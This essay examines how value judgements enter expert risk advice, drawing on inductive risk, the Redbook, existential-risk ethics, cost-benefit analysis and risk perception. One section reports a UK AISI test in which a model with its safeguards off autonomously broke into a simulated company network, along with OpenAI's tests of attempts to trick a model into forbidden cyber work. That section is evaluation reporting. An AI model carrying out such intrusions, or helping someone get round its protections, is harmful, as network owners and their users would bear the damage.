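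A vote count does not show why members dissented. In April Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist and one of the six dissenters, wrote to the National Institutes of Health, which ran the board and had also funded the research. He complained that officials had arranged the March meeting's agenda and speakers to favour publication. The letter became public only because someone leaked it. A minority report would have given officials the dissenters' reasons along with the recommendation. It could also have shown whether the six thought the paper was more likely to be misused than their colleagues did, or agreed about the likelihood but were less willing to take the risk.

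## Value judgements inside technical advice

Suppose all 18 voting members of the biosecurity board had agreed that the Dutch bird flu paper had a one in 1,000 chance of helping someone start a pandemic. They could still have split 12 to 6, because people differ on whether a risk of that size is tolerable. According to the value-free ideal, expert advisers should leave such value judgements to the people they advise and judge hypotheses by the evidence alone. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether advisers can do this.

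### Inductive risk

The American philosopher Richard Rudner attacked the ideal of value-free science in a short 1953 paper, *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. No amount of evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on what happens if the scientist is wrong. Rudner thought people should demand more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists had wanted to be that they would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

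Carl Hempel, another philosopher of science, later called this inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. How serious the risk is depends on the harm each error would do.

Take an adviser who must either warn a minister of a danger or stay silent. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, c1 the cost of a false alarm and c2 the cost of a missed danger. A warning is mistaken with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)c1. Silence is mistaken with probability p, so its expected cost is pc2. The adviser should warn when silence has the higher expected cost:

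pc2 > (1 − p)c1

Adding pc1 to both sides and dividing by c1 + c2 gives the threshold:

p > c1/(c1 + c2)

If a missed danger and a false alarm are equally bad, the adviser should warn when the danger is more likely than not. If a missed danger is 999 times worse than a false alarm, the probability threshold for warning is 1/(1 + 999), or 1 in 1,000.

The formula also shows when a disagreement about facts changes the advice. In the persuasion tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI specialist at 3 per cent. Someone who thinks a missed danger is 999 times worse than a false alarm should warn on either forecast, but if they think it only ten times worse, the threshold is about 9 per cent and they should stay silent on both. The two forecasts lead to different advice only for someone who thinks a missed danger is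 between about 32 and 262 times worse than a false alarm.

The formula makes the simplifying assumption that a warning prevents all the harm. If a warning prevents only half, the threshold for a rare danger roughly doubles. The formula also treats each warning separately. If an adviser warns of many dangers at odds of 1 in 1,000, nearly all the warnings will be false alarms, and a minister who has heard hundreds of them may ignore the next one. Finally, somebody has to measure both mistakes on one scale, which is also a difficulty in cost-benefit analysis.

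### Reporting only the probability

Richard Jeffrey, an American philosopher who worked on probability, replied in 1956 that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let whoever must act on it judge how bad each possible mistake would be. He pointed out that one finding can have many uses. Giving a batch of polio vaccine to children requires stronger evidence that it contains no live virus than giving it to animals does, so no single decision to accept the finding would suit both uses. In the formula, the adviser supplies p, and the minister supplies c1 and c2.

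Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 3 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 3 per cent, and could be wrong about that too. The argument is weak against an ideal reasoner, who could have a degree of belief without accepting anything further. It is stronger against an engineer who gets the probability from a long calculation, because the engineer had to accept many things to complete it.

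Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, examined value judgements in the steps before scientists calculate a probability in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). Her main example was dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Between 1978 and 1990, three groups of pathologists examined liver slides from the same rat experiment and disagreed about which showed cancer. The last group, working for the paper industry, whose mills released dioxin, counted fewer cancers than the first. A pathologist classifying borderline slides risks either exaggerating the danger by calling them all cancerous or hiding it by calling them all harmless. Choosing between these classifications therefore involves a value judgement about inductive risk, the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion from the evidence.

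Douglas found the same problem in choosing a statistical significance level and in choosing the curve used to extrapolate from high doses to low ones. In Weinberg's example of irradiated mice, using a straight line instead of a quadratic curve changed the answer by a factor of 200. Reactor analysts face a similar choice when they have no data on how often two pumps fail for the same reason. A minister who receives the final probability cannot separate these choices from the evidence.

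In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas argues that values may affect how much evidence scientists require but may not take the place of evidence. A pathologist may demand more evidence before calling a slide harmless, because a mistake could lead to deaths, but may not call it cancerous in order to bring about stricter rules. The distinction is sound but hard to enforce, because an outsider can see how the pathologist classified the slide but not why.

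### Hedging, and a minister who needs an answer

The German philosopher Gregor Betz defended the value-free ideal in a 2013 paper, arguing that scientists can avoid arbitrary choices of method by reporting the results of every reasonable choice and weakening their claim until nobody could reasonably doubt it. An adviser could say that a dose of 150 millirem raises the mutation rate in mice by somewhere between 0.0025 and 0.5 per cent, and that nobody knows where in that range the true figure is. The adviser can be as sure of that statement as of the everyday facts that everyone takes for granted, so the consequences of error no longer affect whether to assert it. Betz's model is the IPCC, which gives its authors graded terms for expressing uncertainty.

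Suppose inspectors find a crack in a reactor vessel and the minister must decide by midnight whether to shut the plant down. The chief engineer reports that the chance of a major release this year is between one in a million and one in 1,000. That estimate may be correct, but it does not settle whether to shut the plant down.

The engineer can give a more useful answer without choosing for the minister. Under the formula, the minister should shut the plant down if a release would be more than about a million times worse than a needless shutdown, and keep it running if a release would be less than about 1,000 times worse. Between those ratios, the evidence does not settle the matter. The minister has to judge which mistake is worse and by how much, and ministers are the right people to make that judgement.

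Betz's method therefore handles the demand for a yes or no better than his critics might expect. It has more trouble with the choice of range. The engineer stopped at one in 1,000, presumably because anything worse seemed too unlikely to mention, and that is a decision about which errors matter. Extending the range until nobody could object would avoid the decision, but for a new technology the range might then run from almost zero to 10 per cent, which would be useless to the minister. Hedging also doesn't settle when advisers should speak. An engineer who notices a crack that nobody has asked about must decide whether it is worth reporting, and silence will have the same effect as an assurance that the plant is safe.

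### Whose values to use

If some value judgements are unavoidable, advisers need to know whose values to apply. Douglas points out that scientists have the same duty as anyone else to avoid reckless or negligent harm, so they cannot hand all responsibility for their mistakes to the people they advise. This is a reason for advisers to use their own values, at least where nobody has given them others. Kevin Elliott, in *A Tapestry of Values* (2017), asks scientists to be open about the values that influence them, so that readers can take those values into account. Disclosure works well for one large assumption but badly for the thousands of small ones in a reactor study, which the analysts may not remember making.

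Andrew Schroeder argues in *Democratic Values* (2021) that scientists should normally use the values of the public or its representatives, even when they disagree with those values. This keeps the values of advisory committee members from counting for more than other people's. But members of the public disagree with one another, and few of them have a view on how many needless reactor shutdowns are as bad as one major release of radioactive material. Survey answers can depend on the wording of the questions, and surveys leave out foreigners and people not yet born.

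Elected governments can at least state a policy, and voters can remove them for it. American regulators already use official figures for the value of preventing a death. But a government may have a stake in the result, as the Atomic Energy Commission did when it promoted nuclear power and also paid for the study of its risks. If a government tells its analysts that false alarms are very harmful, it can get a reassuring report without anyone falsifying a number.

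Stephen John, a philosopher at Cambridge, has suggested that scientists who address the public should apply one fixed, high standard of evidence, because they cannot tailor the standard to each listener's values. Listeners would then know what a scientific claim means. However, a high standard guards mainly against false alarms, which for catastrophic risks are usually a lesser mistake than missing a real danger.

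When analysts advise a particular minister, they have most reason to use the elected government's values, provided that they publish those values and repeat the calculation with others. If the recommendation stays the same when they count a missed danger as ten times worse, the choice of values did not matter much. If it changes, legislators know to debate how bad a missed danger would be.

### Assessing a risk and managing it

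American agencies try to keep values out of the science by dividing the work into two stages. A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, described the division in a 1983 report known as the Redbook. Scientists first estimate how large a danger is, which is called risk assessment, and officials then decide what to do about it, taking costs and politics into account, which is called risk management. The committee feared that an assessment would lose credibility if people thought risk management had influenced it.

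In *Evaluating the Expertise of Experts*, Shrader-Frechette (1995) accepted that the separation forces people to give evidence for their claims, but objected that it hides value judgements in the first stage. The Redbook lists five pages of "inference options", choices assessors must make when the science doesn't settle a question, such as how to extrapolate from a small population to a large one. Its committee admitted that policy considerations "inevitably affect, and perhaps determine" some of these choices. Shrader-Frechette suspected that the neutral name helped the committee overlook the contradiction. She argued that if these options are choices about public health made under uncertainty, the people whose health is at stake should have a say in them.

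Her best example is the US Department of Energy's 1992 evaluation of Yucca Mountain in Nevada as a site for storing highly radioactive waste. The department told its scientists to find the site either suitable or unsuitable, did not allow them to say that they could not decide, and counted a failure to prove the site unsuitable as proof that it was suitable. Yet the peer reviewers unanimously warned that standard statistical methods could not quantify some of the uncertainties about future earthquakes and volcanoes. The department's instructions for a scientific assessment had in effect treated rejecting a good site as a worse mistake than accepting a bad one.

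Shrader-Frechette proposed that agencies and the public agree in advance on default rules for such gaps, including who bears the burden of proof. Scientists would still make the scientific judgements. Organised interests could dominate the negotiations, but a company would find it harder to shape a general rule to favour its own product than to influence a single assessment. The Redbook committee had already recommended written guidelines for inference, and had asked agencies to keep the two stages conceptually distinct without assigning them to separate organisations. Its position was therefore closer to Shrader-Frechette's than the usual summary suggests. They disagreed mainly about who should write the guidelines.

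### A moral outlook in the study of extinction

Some critics make the same complaint about existential risk studies, the academic field that investigates human extinction and other global catastrophes. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, wrote from inside the field, at research centres in Oxford and Cambridge. They argued that its most influential work follows a "techno-utopian approach" that combines three moral views:

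- Transhumanism values the prospect of people becoming enhanced or "posthuman" beings.
- Total utilitarianism aims for the largest possible sum of well-being, including that of people who do not yet exist.
- Strong longtermism holds that effects on the far future should often decide what people do now.

Cremer and Kemp found these views in the field's basic definition of existential catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom includes a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity". His definition therefore puts a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technical progress in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Toby Ord uses a more neutral phrase, "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential", but Cremer and Kemp thought this was worse, because analysts must decide what that potential is before they can list the threats to it, and readers can challenge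 Bostrom's values more easily because he states them. When Ord estimated a one in six chance of existential catastrophe within a century, journalists repeatedly reported it as the chance of extinction, although his definition also covers permanent collapse and dystopia.

The threshold formula shows how much such views can matter. Suppose a false alarm about a technology would do as much harm as a million deaths. An analyst who counts only the 8 billion people now alive should warn if the chance of extinction is above about one in 8,000. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate of 10 million billion future people if humanity stays on Earth. An analyst who agrees with the first on every fact but counts all those future people should warn if the chance is above about one in 10 billion.

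Cremer and Kemp also found the techno-utopian outlook in the field's recommendations. Ord's book *The Precipice* ranks AI as the largest existential risk of the coming century but supports research into making advanced AI safe, not delaying or stopping its development. A think tank repeated this advice in a report for British policymakers. The field is more willing to restrict dangerous biology, perhaps, Cremer and Kemp suggested, because AI is central to the techno-utopian future.

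Cremer and Kemp proposed that researchers study the causes of catastrophe separately from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society. They wanted the field to borrow from disaster research, which studies people's vulnerability and exposure as well as the hazard, to recruit more widely, and to let citizens deliberate about which risks to take. In a summary added when the essay was republished, they warned that the field could otherwise recommend responses that do more harm than good (Cremer and Kemp, 2024). One of their examples was Bostrom's discussion of ubiquitous surveillance as a protection against dangerous inventions.

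Defenders of the field reply that people need not be utilitarians or longtermists to want to prevent extinction. Ord himself appeals to duties between generations and to the virtues of a civilisation. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if they count only their living citizens. The arithmetic supports them for any risk as large as the tournament's forecasts, since the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is about 30 times the threshold for an analyst who ignores future people. Cremer and Kemp had already accepted that extinction is wrong on many moral views, and denied only that these views also support strong longtermism. Their objection is therefore most serious for tiny risks, and for outcomes such as stagnation that are bad only on some views of what humanity is for.

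The complaint that the field will not consider stopping a technology is less accurate now than when it was made. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, one of the organisations Cremer and Kemp discuss, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models, and groups with similar funders now campaign for a complete halt. Evidently, people with the same moral outlook can support either developing a technology or stopping it.

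Cremer and Kemp's proposal to separate risk analysis from ethics resembles the Redbook's division, so it is open to Shrader-Frechette's objection. Someone who studies only "catastrophic risks" must still decide what counts as a catastrophe, as the organisers of the Delphi study on AI did when they set their thresholds. Cremer and Kemp concede that risk analysis will always be partly subjective, and ask researchers to state their assumptions openly.

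### The AI Security Institute's test of GPT-6.2 Astra

Testing an actual system involves less speculation than estimating the chance of extinction, but it still involves choices about which errors to risk. On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to find out whether a model could discover and exploit a way into a network with no deliberately planted weakness.

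GPT-6.2 Astra had to obtain an administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password that would give it control of the research department's computers. It succeeded in all 12 attempts. The previous version, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to the end, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its 12 successes imply a success rate of at least 78 per cent on this network, at the 95 per cent confidence level. They are much weaker evidence about other networks, because every attempt was against the same one.

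The test conditions affect what anyone can infer about a real attack:

| Condition | Likely effect compared with a real attack |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off | Easier than with the public version |
| No security staff watched or responded | Easier |
| A Windows feature that protects passwords was off | Easier |
| A router error let the models reach internal services directly | Easier |
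| The network was small, with no cloud systems or real users | Unclear: fewer ways in, but less to search |
| The models had no internet access and no human help | Harder |

The AI Security Institute chose to test the model without safeguards, which makes sense if the worry is a criminal who steals the model or gets round its protections. Testing this way reduces the risk of missing a danger, but it makes the public version look more dangerous than it is. The institute stated that the results do not describe the model in public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also reports the institute's view that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling", since passing a test does not reveal how much more a model could do.

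Some of this care was lost in news coverage. Constantin's (2026) article, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gave the median time and the main caveats, but its headline used the time from the fastest of the 12 runs.

The institute went beyond measurement when it said the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating, the highest level of cyber capability in the company's safety rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out two conditions, either of which is enough for that rating. The first is that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. The institute's result is relevant to the second condition.

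Whether it meets that condition depends on how the words are defined. The institute saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which is good evidence that the attacks were new. It is more debatable whether a network with a misconfigured router and nobody defending it was "hardened". Other evidence is mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that in the company's tests on real software and hardware, the model solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges and none in the top "Elite" class. The rating is reasonable on this evidence, but a careful evaluator who worried more about false alarms could have withheld it.

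OpenAI had to make the same judgement about inductive risk. Before it rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical, OpenAI said it could not rule that level out, and it strengthened its safeguards without waiting for proof. It thereby treated a missed danger as much worse than a false alarm. It then separately judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the model into helping with forbidden cyber work, the model refused 91.5 per cent of requests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers of protection should catch some of the remaining 8.5 per cent, but no test can determine how many successful requests are acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says companies must also weigh the benefits to defenders, who use the same skills to find and repair flaws. Companies earn money from a release, but other people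 would suffer most of the damage from an attack, so a company that used only its own costs in the formula would set the threshold too high.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which had reviewed the network's design, issued advice based on the result the same day. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) urged all organisations to revisit their risk assessments. Reviewing defences does little harm if the alarm is false, so a modest chance that the test reflects real attacks is enough to justify it. Taking the model off the market would do much more harm if the alarm were false, so a minister would need stronger evidence than 12 attacks on one simulated network with no security team to respond.

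## Whether calculation can replace political judgement

A minister who asks whether a false alarm would do more harm than a missed danger is weighing costs against benefits. Cost-benefit analysis does this for whole policies by adding up each one's expected gains and losses in one unit, usually money. Some of its supporters want governments to fund every measure against catastrophe whose expected benefits exceed its costs. That would leave elected politicians with little to decide after the analysis.

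### From a risk estimate to a recommendation

An analyst lists the options, estimates how each would change the probability of each outcome, puts a value on the outcomes, discounts future ones and adds everything up. Finally, the analyst varies the assumptions to see whether the recommendation changes. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley follow all these steps for the US government and three dangers: nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters.

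They compare carrying on as now with a ten-year package of measures that includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, a network that searches waste water for unfamiliar pathogens, arms-control work and research on AI safety. The items they price come to about $320 billion, and they allow $400 billion for the whole package.

Shulman and Thornley take their probabilities from Toby Ord, who put the risk over a century at 10 per cent for an existential catastrophe caused by AI, 3 per cent for one caused by an engineered pandemic and 5 per cent for a full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17 per cent. That is about 1.85 per cent per decade if the risk stays constant. Shulman and Thornley count only disasters that kill at least 5 billion people, and they assume that the package would cut the ten-year risk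 by 0.1 percentage points. To defend this figure, they ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit the available evidence about ours, and to accept that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them.

To value the lives saved, analysts use a figure called the value of a statistical life. Suppose people will each pay $700 to reduce their risk of dying this year by one in 10,000. Ten thousand such people would together pay $7 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. American agencies infer these amounts from surveys and from the extra wages that workers demand for dangerous jobs. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

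With a world population below 9 billion, a disaster of this size would kill at least five-ninths of humanity. If Americans run the same risk as everyone else, the package cuts each American's chance of dying by about 0.055 percentage points. In a population of 330 million, that saves 181,500 lives on average. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Agencies also discount later benefits, partly because money spent now could have earned a return elsewhere. Shulman and Thornley use the highest official rate, 7 per cent a year, and assume that the whole benefit arrives after ten years. Dividing by 1.07 to the tenth power gives $646 billion, comfortably more than the cost.

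The first two rows below are their own cautious and preferred versions. The other two apply the same formula to a less effective package.

| Cut in ten-year risk | Value per life | Discount rate | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | $7 million | 7% | $646 billion |
| 0.5 points | $11.8 million | 3% | $8.05 trillion |
| 0.05 points | $7 million | 7% | $323 billion |
| 0.01 points | $11.8 million | 3% | $161 billion |

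On the cautious assumptions, the package breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. That is roughly one-thirtieth of the risk if Ord's estimates are right, but a third if the true risk is ten times smaller. The recommendation holds at any official value for a life and any official discount rate. It depends much more on how large the risk is and how much of it the package would remove, and nobody has measured either.

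### The case for doing the sum

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations from 2009 to 2012, thinks people need such calculations because they fear the wrong things. They judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example, so they worry about a disaster that was in the news and forget one that has not happened lately. Strong emotion also makes them neglect probability. When Sunstein described a death from cancer to law students in gruesome terms, they offered to pay only somewhat more to remove a risk ten times larger.

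Misplaced fear can kill people. The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more people died on American roads in the year after the attacks of 11 September 2001 because travellers drove instead of flying. Sunstein argues that a general rule of precaution doesn't help, because every option carries risks. A government that closes nuclear plants as a precaution may burn more coal, which also kills people. An analyst who has to list the effects of each option is less likely to overlook the deaths from coal.

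The method has also helped regulators resist industry. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration considered relaxing the limits on lead in petrol. Analysts at the Environmental Protection Agency then calculated that the benefits of removing nearly all the lead far exceeded the cost to refiners, and in 1985 the agency tightened the limit sharply.

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, applied this reasoning to extinction in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. He put the cost of losing the human race at $600 trillion, or roughly $100,000 for each person then alive, which is very low by the standards of American agencies. Even so, a one in 10 million chance of extinction each year has an expected cost of $60 million a year, enough to matter when a government decides whether to fund a particle collider. If the physicists who assessed the Brookhaven collider were right to put the risk from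 strange matter below 2 in a billion, the expected cost falls below $1.2 million. Posner also recommended working backwards by dividing what a government spends on preventing a disaster by the disaster's cost. This gives a rough idea of how likely officials must think the disaster is, and ministers can compare the implied odds across dangers.

Shulman and Thornley's most convincing argument does not rely on speculative probabilities. Economists have estimated that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have struck about once a century, so the yearly chance is about 1 per cent. Cutting it to 0.8 per cent would be worth 0.2 per cent of $16 trillion, or $32 billion a year. The pandemic measures in their package would cost about $30 billion a year, and Shulman and Thornley think these measures would cut the yearly chance by more than 0.2 percentage points. The United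 States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019. A voter who rejects what Ord wrote about AI can still conclude from these figures that the government was neglecting pandemic risk.

Calculation only partly disciplines lobbying. In *Policy Analysis as Heuristic Aid*, Rowen described how agencies use analysis to promote what they already make. As the Apollo programme neared its end, NASA's staff searched for tasks that astronauts could do in space and argued that the benefits would exceed the costs. Rowen, a former president of RAND, still thought partisan analysis had some use, because opponents can attack a published assumption more easily than a minister's private hunch. But they need their own analysts to do so.

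### Two strategies for a nuclear power

Better data would not settle every choice. In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture he gave in Chile, Dahl (1985) compared two strategies for the United States. The first offers a good chance of avoiding nuclear war indefinitely, but if war came, it would kill almost everyone in the country. The second makes war considerably more likely, but the war would kill only about a quarter of the population.

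Dahl gave no probabilities. Suppose that the country has 340 million people and that the chance of war is 1 per cent under the first strategy and 4 per cent under the second. The expected deaths are:

- First strategy: 0.01 × 340 million = 3.4 million
- Second strategy: 0.04 × 85 million = 3.4 million

If everyone runs an equal risk, each citizen's chance of dying is also the same under both strategies, at 1 per cent. An analyst who counts deaths would have to call the strategies equally good, yet few people would be content to choose between them by tossing a coin.

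Someone must still decide whether 340 million deaths are exactly four times as bad as 85 million, and no experiment can settle the question. An analyst can build other answers into the calculation by raising the share of the population killed to some power. With a power of two, the first strategy, which has a 1% chance of killing everyone, scores 0.01 × 1² = 0.01. The second, which has a 4% chance of killing a quarter of the population, scores 0.04 × (1/4)² = 0.0025, so the first is four times as bad. With a power of one half, the scores are 0.01 and 0.02, and the second is twice as bad. A person who mourns the end of a nation, with its language and all its later generations, will want a power above one, while a person who thinks the worst step is the one from peace to any nuclear war will want a power below one.

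Dahl makes a similar point about attitudes to risk. People who try to avoid the worst possible result will favour the second strategy, while those who want the best chance of no war at all will favour the first.

The tally also leaves out foreigners. A strategy that spares three-quarters of Americans might do so by destroying the other side's cities first. Dahl asked when, if ever, a government may kill civilians on that scale, one of several moral questions on which he said weapons experts have no special competence. Smoke from burning cities could also ruin harvests in countries that took no part in the war. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate of 5.5 billion expected deaths from famine after a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia, though some climate scientists doubt the effect would be so severe.

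Exact ties hardly ever happen, but analysts rarely know the odds well enough to rule one out. Martin Hellman, an engineer, put the yearly chance of a nuclear war starting from a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962 at between 0.02 and 0.5 per cent, a 25-fold range. If the odds for Dahl's strategies are that uncertain, a calculated advantage of 20 or 30 per cent for one of them means very little.

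A better reply is that analysts could ask citizens how they feel about large losses and put the answers into the formula, but those answers can depend on how the question is worded. In his lecture, Dahl described an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In the original study, 72 per cent chose the certain programme. When the researchers described the same programme as one in which 400 people would die, only 22 per cent chose it. Experts were as inconsistent as everybody else. An analyst who surveyed the public about Dahl's strategies would therefore have to choose the wording, and could get either answer by changing it.

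### Hard numbers and soft values

The American legal scholar Laurence Tribe argued in *Policy Science: Analysis or Ideology?* (1972) that analysts favour what they can measure and that their neutral language makes choices about goals look like technical matters. Rowen summarises other criticisms: that analysts usually work within limits set by their clients' interests, care more about results than about how people reach a decision, and tend to prefer efficiency to a fair distribution.

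Tribe returned to the subject four years later in *Ways Not to Think About Plastic Trees*. The chapter is named after more than 900 artificial trees and shrubs that Los Angeles officials decided to put along a road where the soil was too shallow for real ones. If only people's wants matter, and advertising can teach them to want plastic trees, an analyst has no grounds for objecting. Tribe objected because he thought people have responsibilities towards nature that a sum of their wants leaves out.

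Tribe conceded much of the technical complaint in this chapter. He wrote that nothing in the method prevents an analyst from including beauty, fairness or respect for future generations. The analyst can treat such a value as a constraint and calculate what it would cost to respect it. For example, a cost-benefit study of the polluted Delaware estuary had put dollar values on better swimming, fishing and boating, but not on the life in the water. An observer who cared about the fish could say how clean the water should be for their sake, and the analyst could calculate the cost. Elected officials would then have to decide whether protecting the fish was worth that cost.

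Tribe blamed the neglect of soft values mainly on the way people use analysis. Clients want a number that looks objective, so analysts are under pressure to leave out whatever they can't quantify. Future generations can't hire analysts to represent their interests. One could make a similar complaint about Shulman and Thornley's calculation, which counts only American deaths. They chose this deliberately, to show that the package's benefits exceed its costs even for a selfish country, and they say that foreign lives are a further reason to fund it.

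Tribe's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a large decision changes the people who make it, so their present wants are a poor measure of the result. He compared an analyst who ignores this to someone shooting at a target attached to the shooter's own arm. If a government prevented engineered plagues by monitoring every laboratory, for instance, the next generation might no longer mind being watched. Analysts who surveyed that generation could then report that surveillance had done it little harm.

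Rowen accepted that the criticisms apply to bad analysis, which he thought was common, and to any claim that analysis provides a rule for choice. He thought they applied much less to the main use of analysis, which is to help people who do not yet know what they want. Studies of a proposed dam at Tocks Island on the Delaware had found other ways to control floods and supply water to New Jersey, and Rowen thought that many of the participants had learned something from them. He also pointed out that a narrow study can be enough to stop a bad project, such as a supersonic airliner that would never pay for itself. This defence of analysis is good but modest, because Rowen gives up the claim that decisions should follow from the final number.

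### What social science does not know

The political scientist Edward Banfield doubted that analysts knew enough to help even in this way. He surveyed the new profession in *Policy Science as Metaphysical Madness* (1977). Annual federal spending on applied social research had risen from about $235 million in 1965 to almost $1 billion in 1975, but he could not think of one programme that the government had ended or substantially revised because of an evaluation.

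Banfield accepted that mathematical methods had worked well in the Second World War for problems such as how best to search for a pilot lost at sea. Such problems have a clear aim and a few measurable quantities. He argued that in important policy questions, nobody can identify all the factors that matter, weigh conflicting aims without being arbitrary, or assign probabilities without guessing. He called these questions "difficulties to be coped with" rather than "puzzles to be solved", and thought they required prudence, by which he meant virtue combined with wisdom.

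One of Banfield's examples concerns nuclear weapons. In 1967 the analyst Alain Enthoven advised the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, to approve a thin system of missile defences to protect American missile silos. The army wanted to defend cities and carried on with its own plan despite McNamara's order. Enthoven later wrote that he would probably have given different advice if he had understood the army better. Banfield asked how any analyst could have foreseen that the army would disregard the secretary. The same uncertainty affects Shulman and Thornley's package, which will cut the risk of a pandemic only if the agencies involved buy the equipment, maintain it and act on the warnings.

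A later experiment contradicted another of Banfield's examples. He quoted the sociologist Peter Rossi, who said that more than 200 studies had found that smaller classes do almost nothing for pupils' learning. Rossi added that this research had virtually no effect on policy, and that almost every proposal for better education still called for smaller classes. In the late 1980s, Tennessee randomly assigned thousands of young children to small or ordinary classes, and those in the small classes learned more. Banfield was right that social scientists knew less than they thought, but it took a controlled experiment to correct them, and he had expected such experiments to be too slow and costly to be much use.

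Governments cannot run a controlled experiment on the end of civilisation, so his scepticism has more force there. But prudent politicians have no better source of probabilities than analysts do, because they have no experience of an engineered pandemic either. To assess Shulman and Thornley's package, governments also need only judge whether the measures would cut the risk by more than the break-even 0.06 points. Experienced politicians may be good judges of whether the agencies will do what they promise, which is part of that question.

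### Risks that people dread

Banfield thought analysts knew too little about society. Paul Slovic, an American psychologist, found that analysts were also measuring something different from what the public cared about. His 1987 article in the journal Science described studies in which people ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and a group of college students both ranked nuclear power first, while a group of professional risk assessors ranked it twentieth. The experts ranked X-rays seventh, while the League's members ranked them twenty-second.

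The experts' rankings closely followed the number of people each activity kills in a year. Lay people also thought that nuclear power killed few people in an average year, so ignorance of the death toll did not explain their answers. They rated it as risky because they expected a bad year to be terrible. Slovic found that lay judgements depended heavily on two groups of features. People dread hazards that they cannot control, that could kill many at once and that endanger some people while others benefit. They also worry about hazards that are new, invisible or slow to show their effects.

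Several of these are sensible reasons for concern about a technology. An annual average does not reveal whether a technology could kill many people at once, as Dahl's two strategies show. People who live beside a reactor and never agreed to it have a complaint that skiers do not, even if both groups face the same odds. A technology's novelty is some evidence that experts' estimates of its risks are unreliable.

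Analysts can account for people's dread of certain deaths by putting a higher value on preventing them. The Environmental Protection Agency and the British Treasury have recommended higher values for deaths from cancer than for accidental ones, and Shulman and Thornley suggest doing the same for engineered plagues and nuclear winter. These higher values account for how unpleasant the deaths are, but not for whether anyone asked the people at risk. Compensating those people more for a danger imposed on them would still not give them a say in it.

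Dread is also a poor guide to the facts. In experiments that Slovic ran with Melissa Finucane and others, people who learned that a technology had large benefits came to think it less risky, although they had received no information about its risks. Advertisers could exploit this as easily as alarmists could. The public's judgements therefore deserve more weight on which features of a risk matter than on how probable the harm is.

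### Values and blunders

Sunstein accepts that the public should decide which values guide policy. He wrote in 2005 that democratic governments should respond to people's "values, not to their blunders". Analysts would combine scientists' estimates of the probabilities with the public's values, measured by people's own willingness to pay. In principle, this gives citizens the policies they would want if they had the facts right.

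In a 2006 article in the Harvard Law Review, the law professor Dan Kahan, with Slovic and two other colleagues, replied that people's values are not so easy to separate from their mistakes. They argued that people judge a danger partly by what regulating it would mean for the kind of society they prefer. Individualists who respect hierarchy tend to think industrial pollution is safe, because limits on it imply that markets and business leaders have failed. Egalitarians, who often blame industry for inequality, tend to think pollution is dangerous. Kahan and his colleagues concluded that an official who dismisses either belief as a mistake is also taking sides between ways of life.

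Kahan and his colleagues later tested whether skill with numbers helps people agree. They gave participants a small table of results that was easy to misread. When the figures were about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers did better whatever their politics. When the same figures were about gun control and crime, skill helped mostly when the correct answer supported the participant's own side. Conservatives who were good with numbers did little better than other conservatives at seeing that a gun law had worked, and the same was true of liberals when the law had failed.

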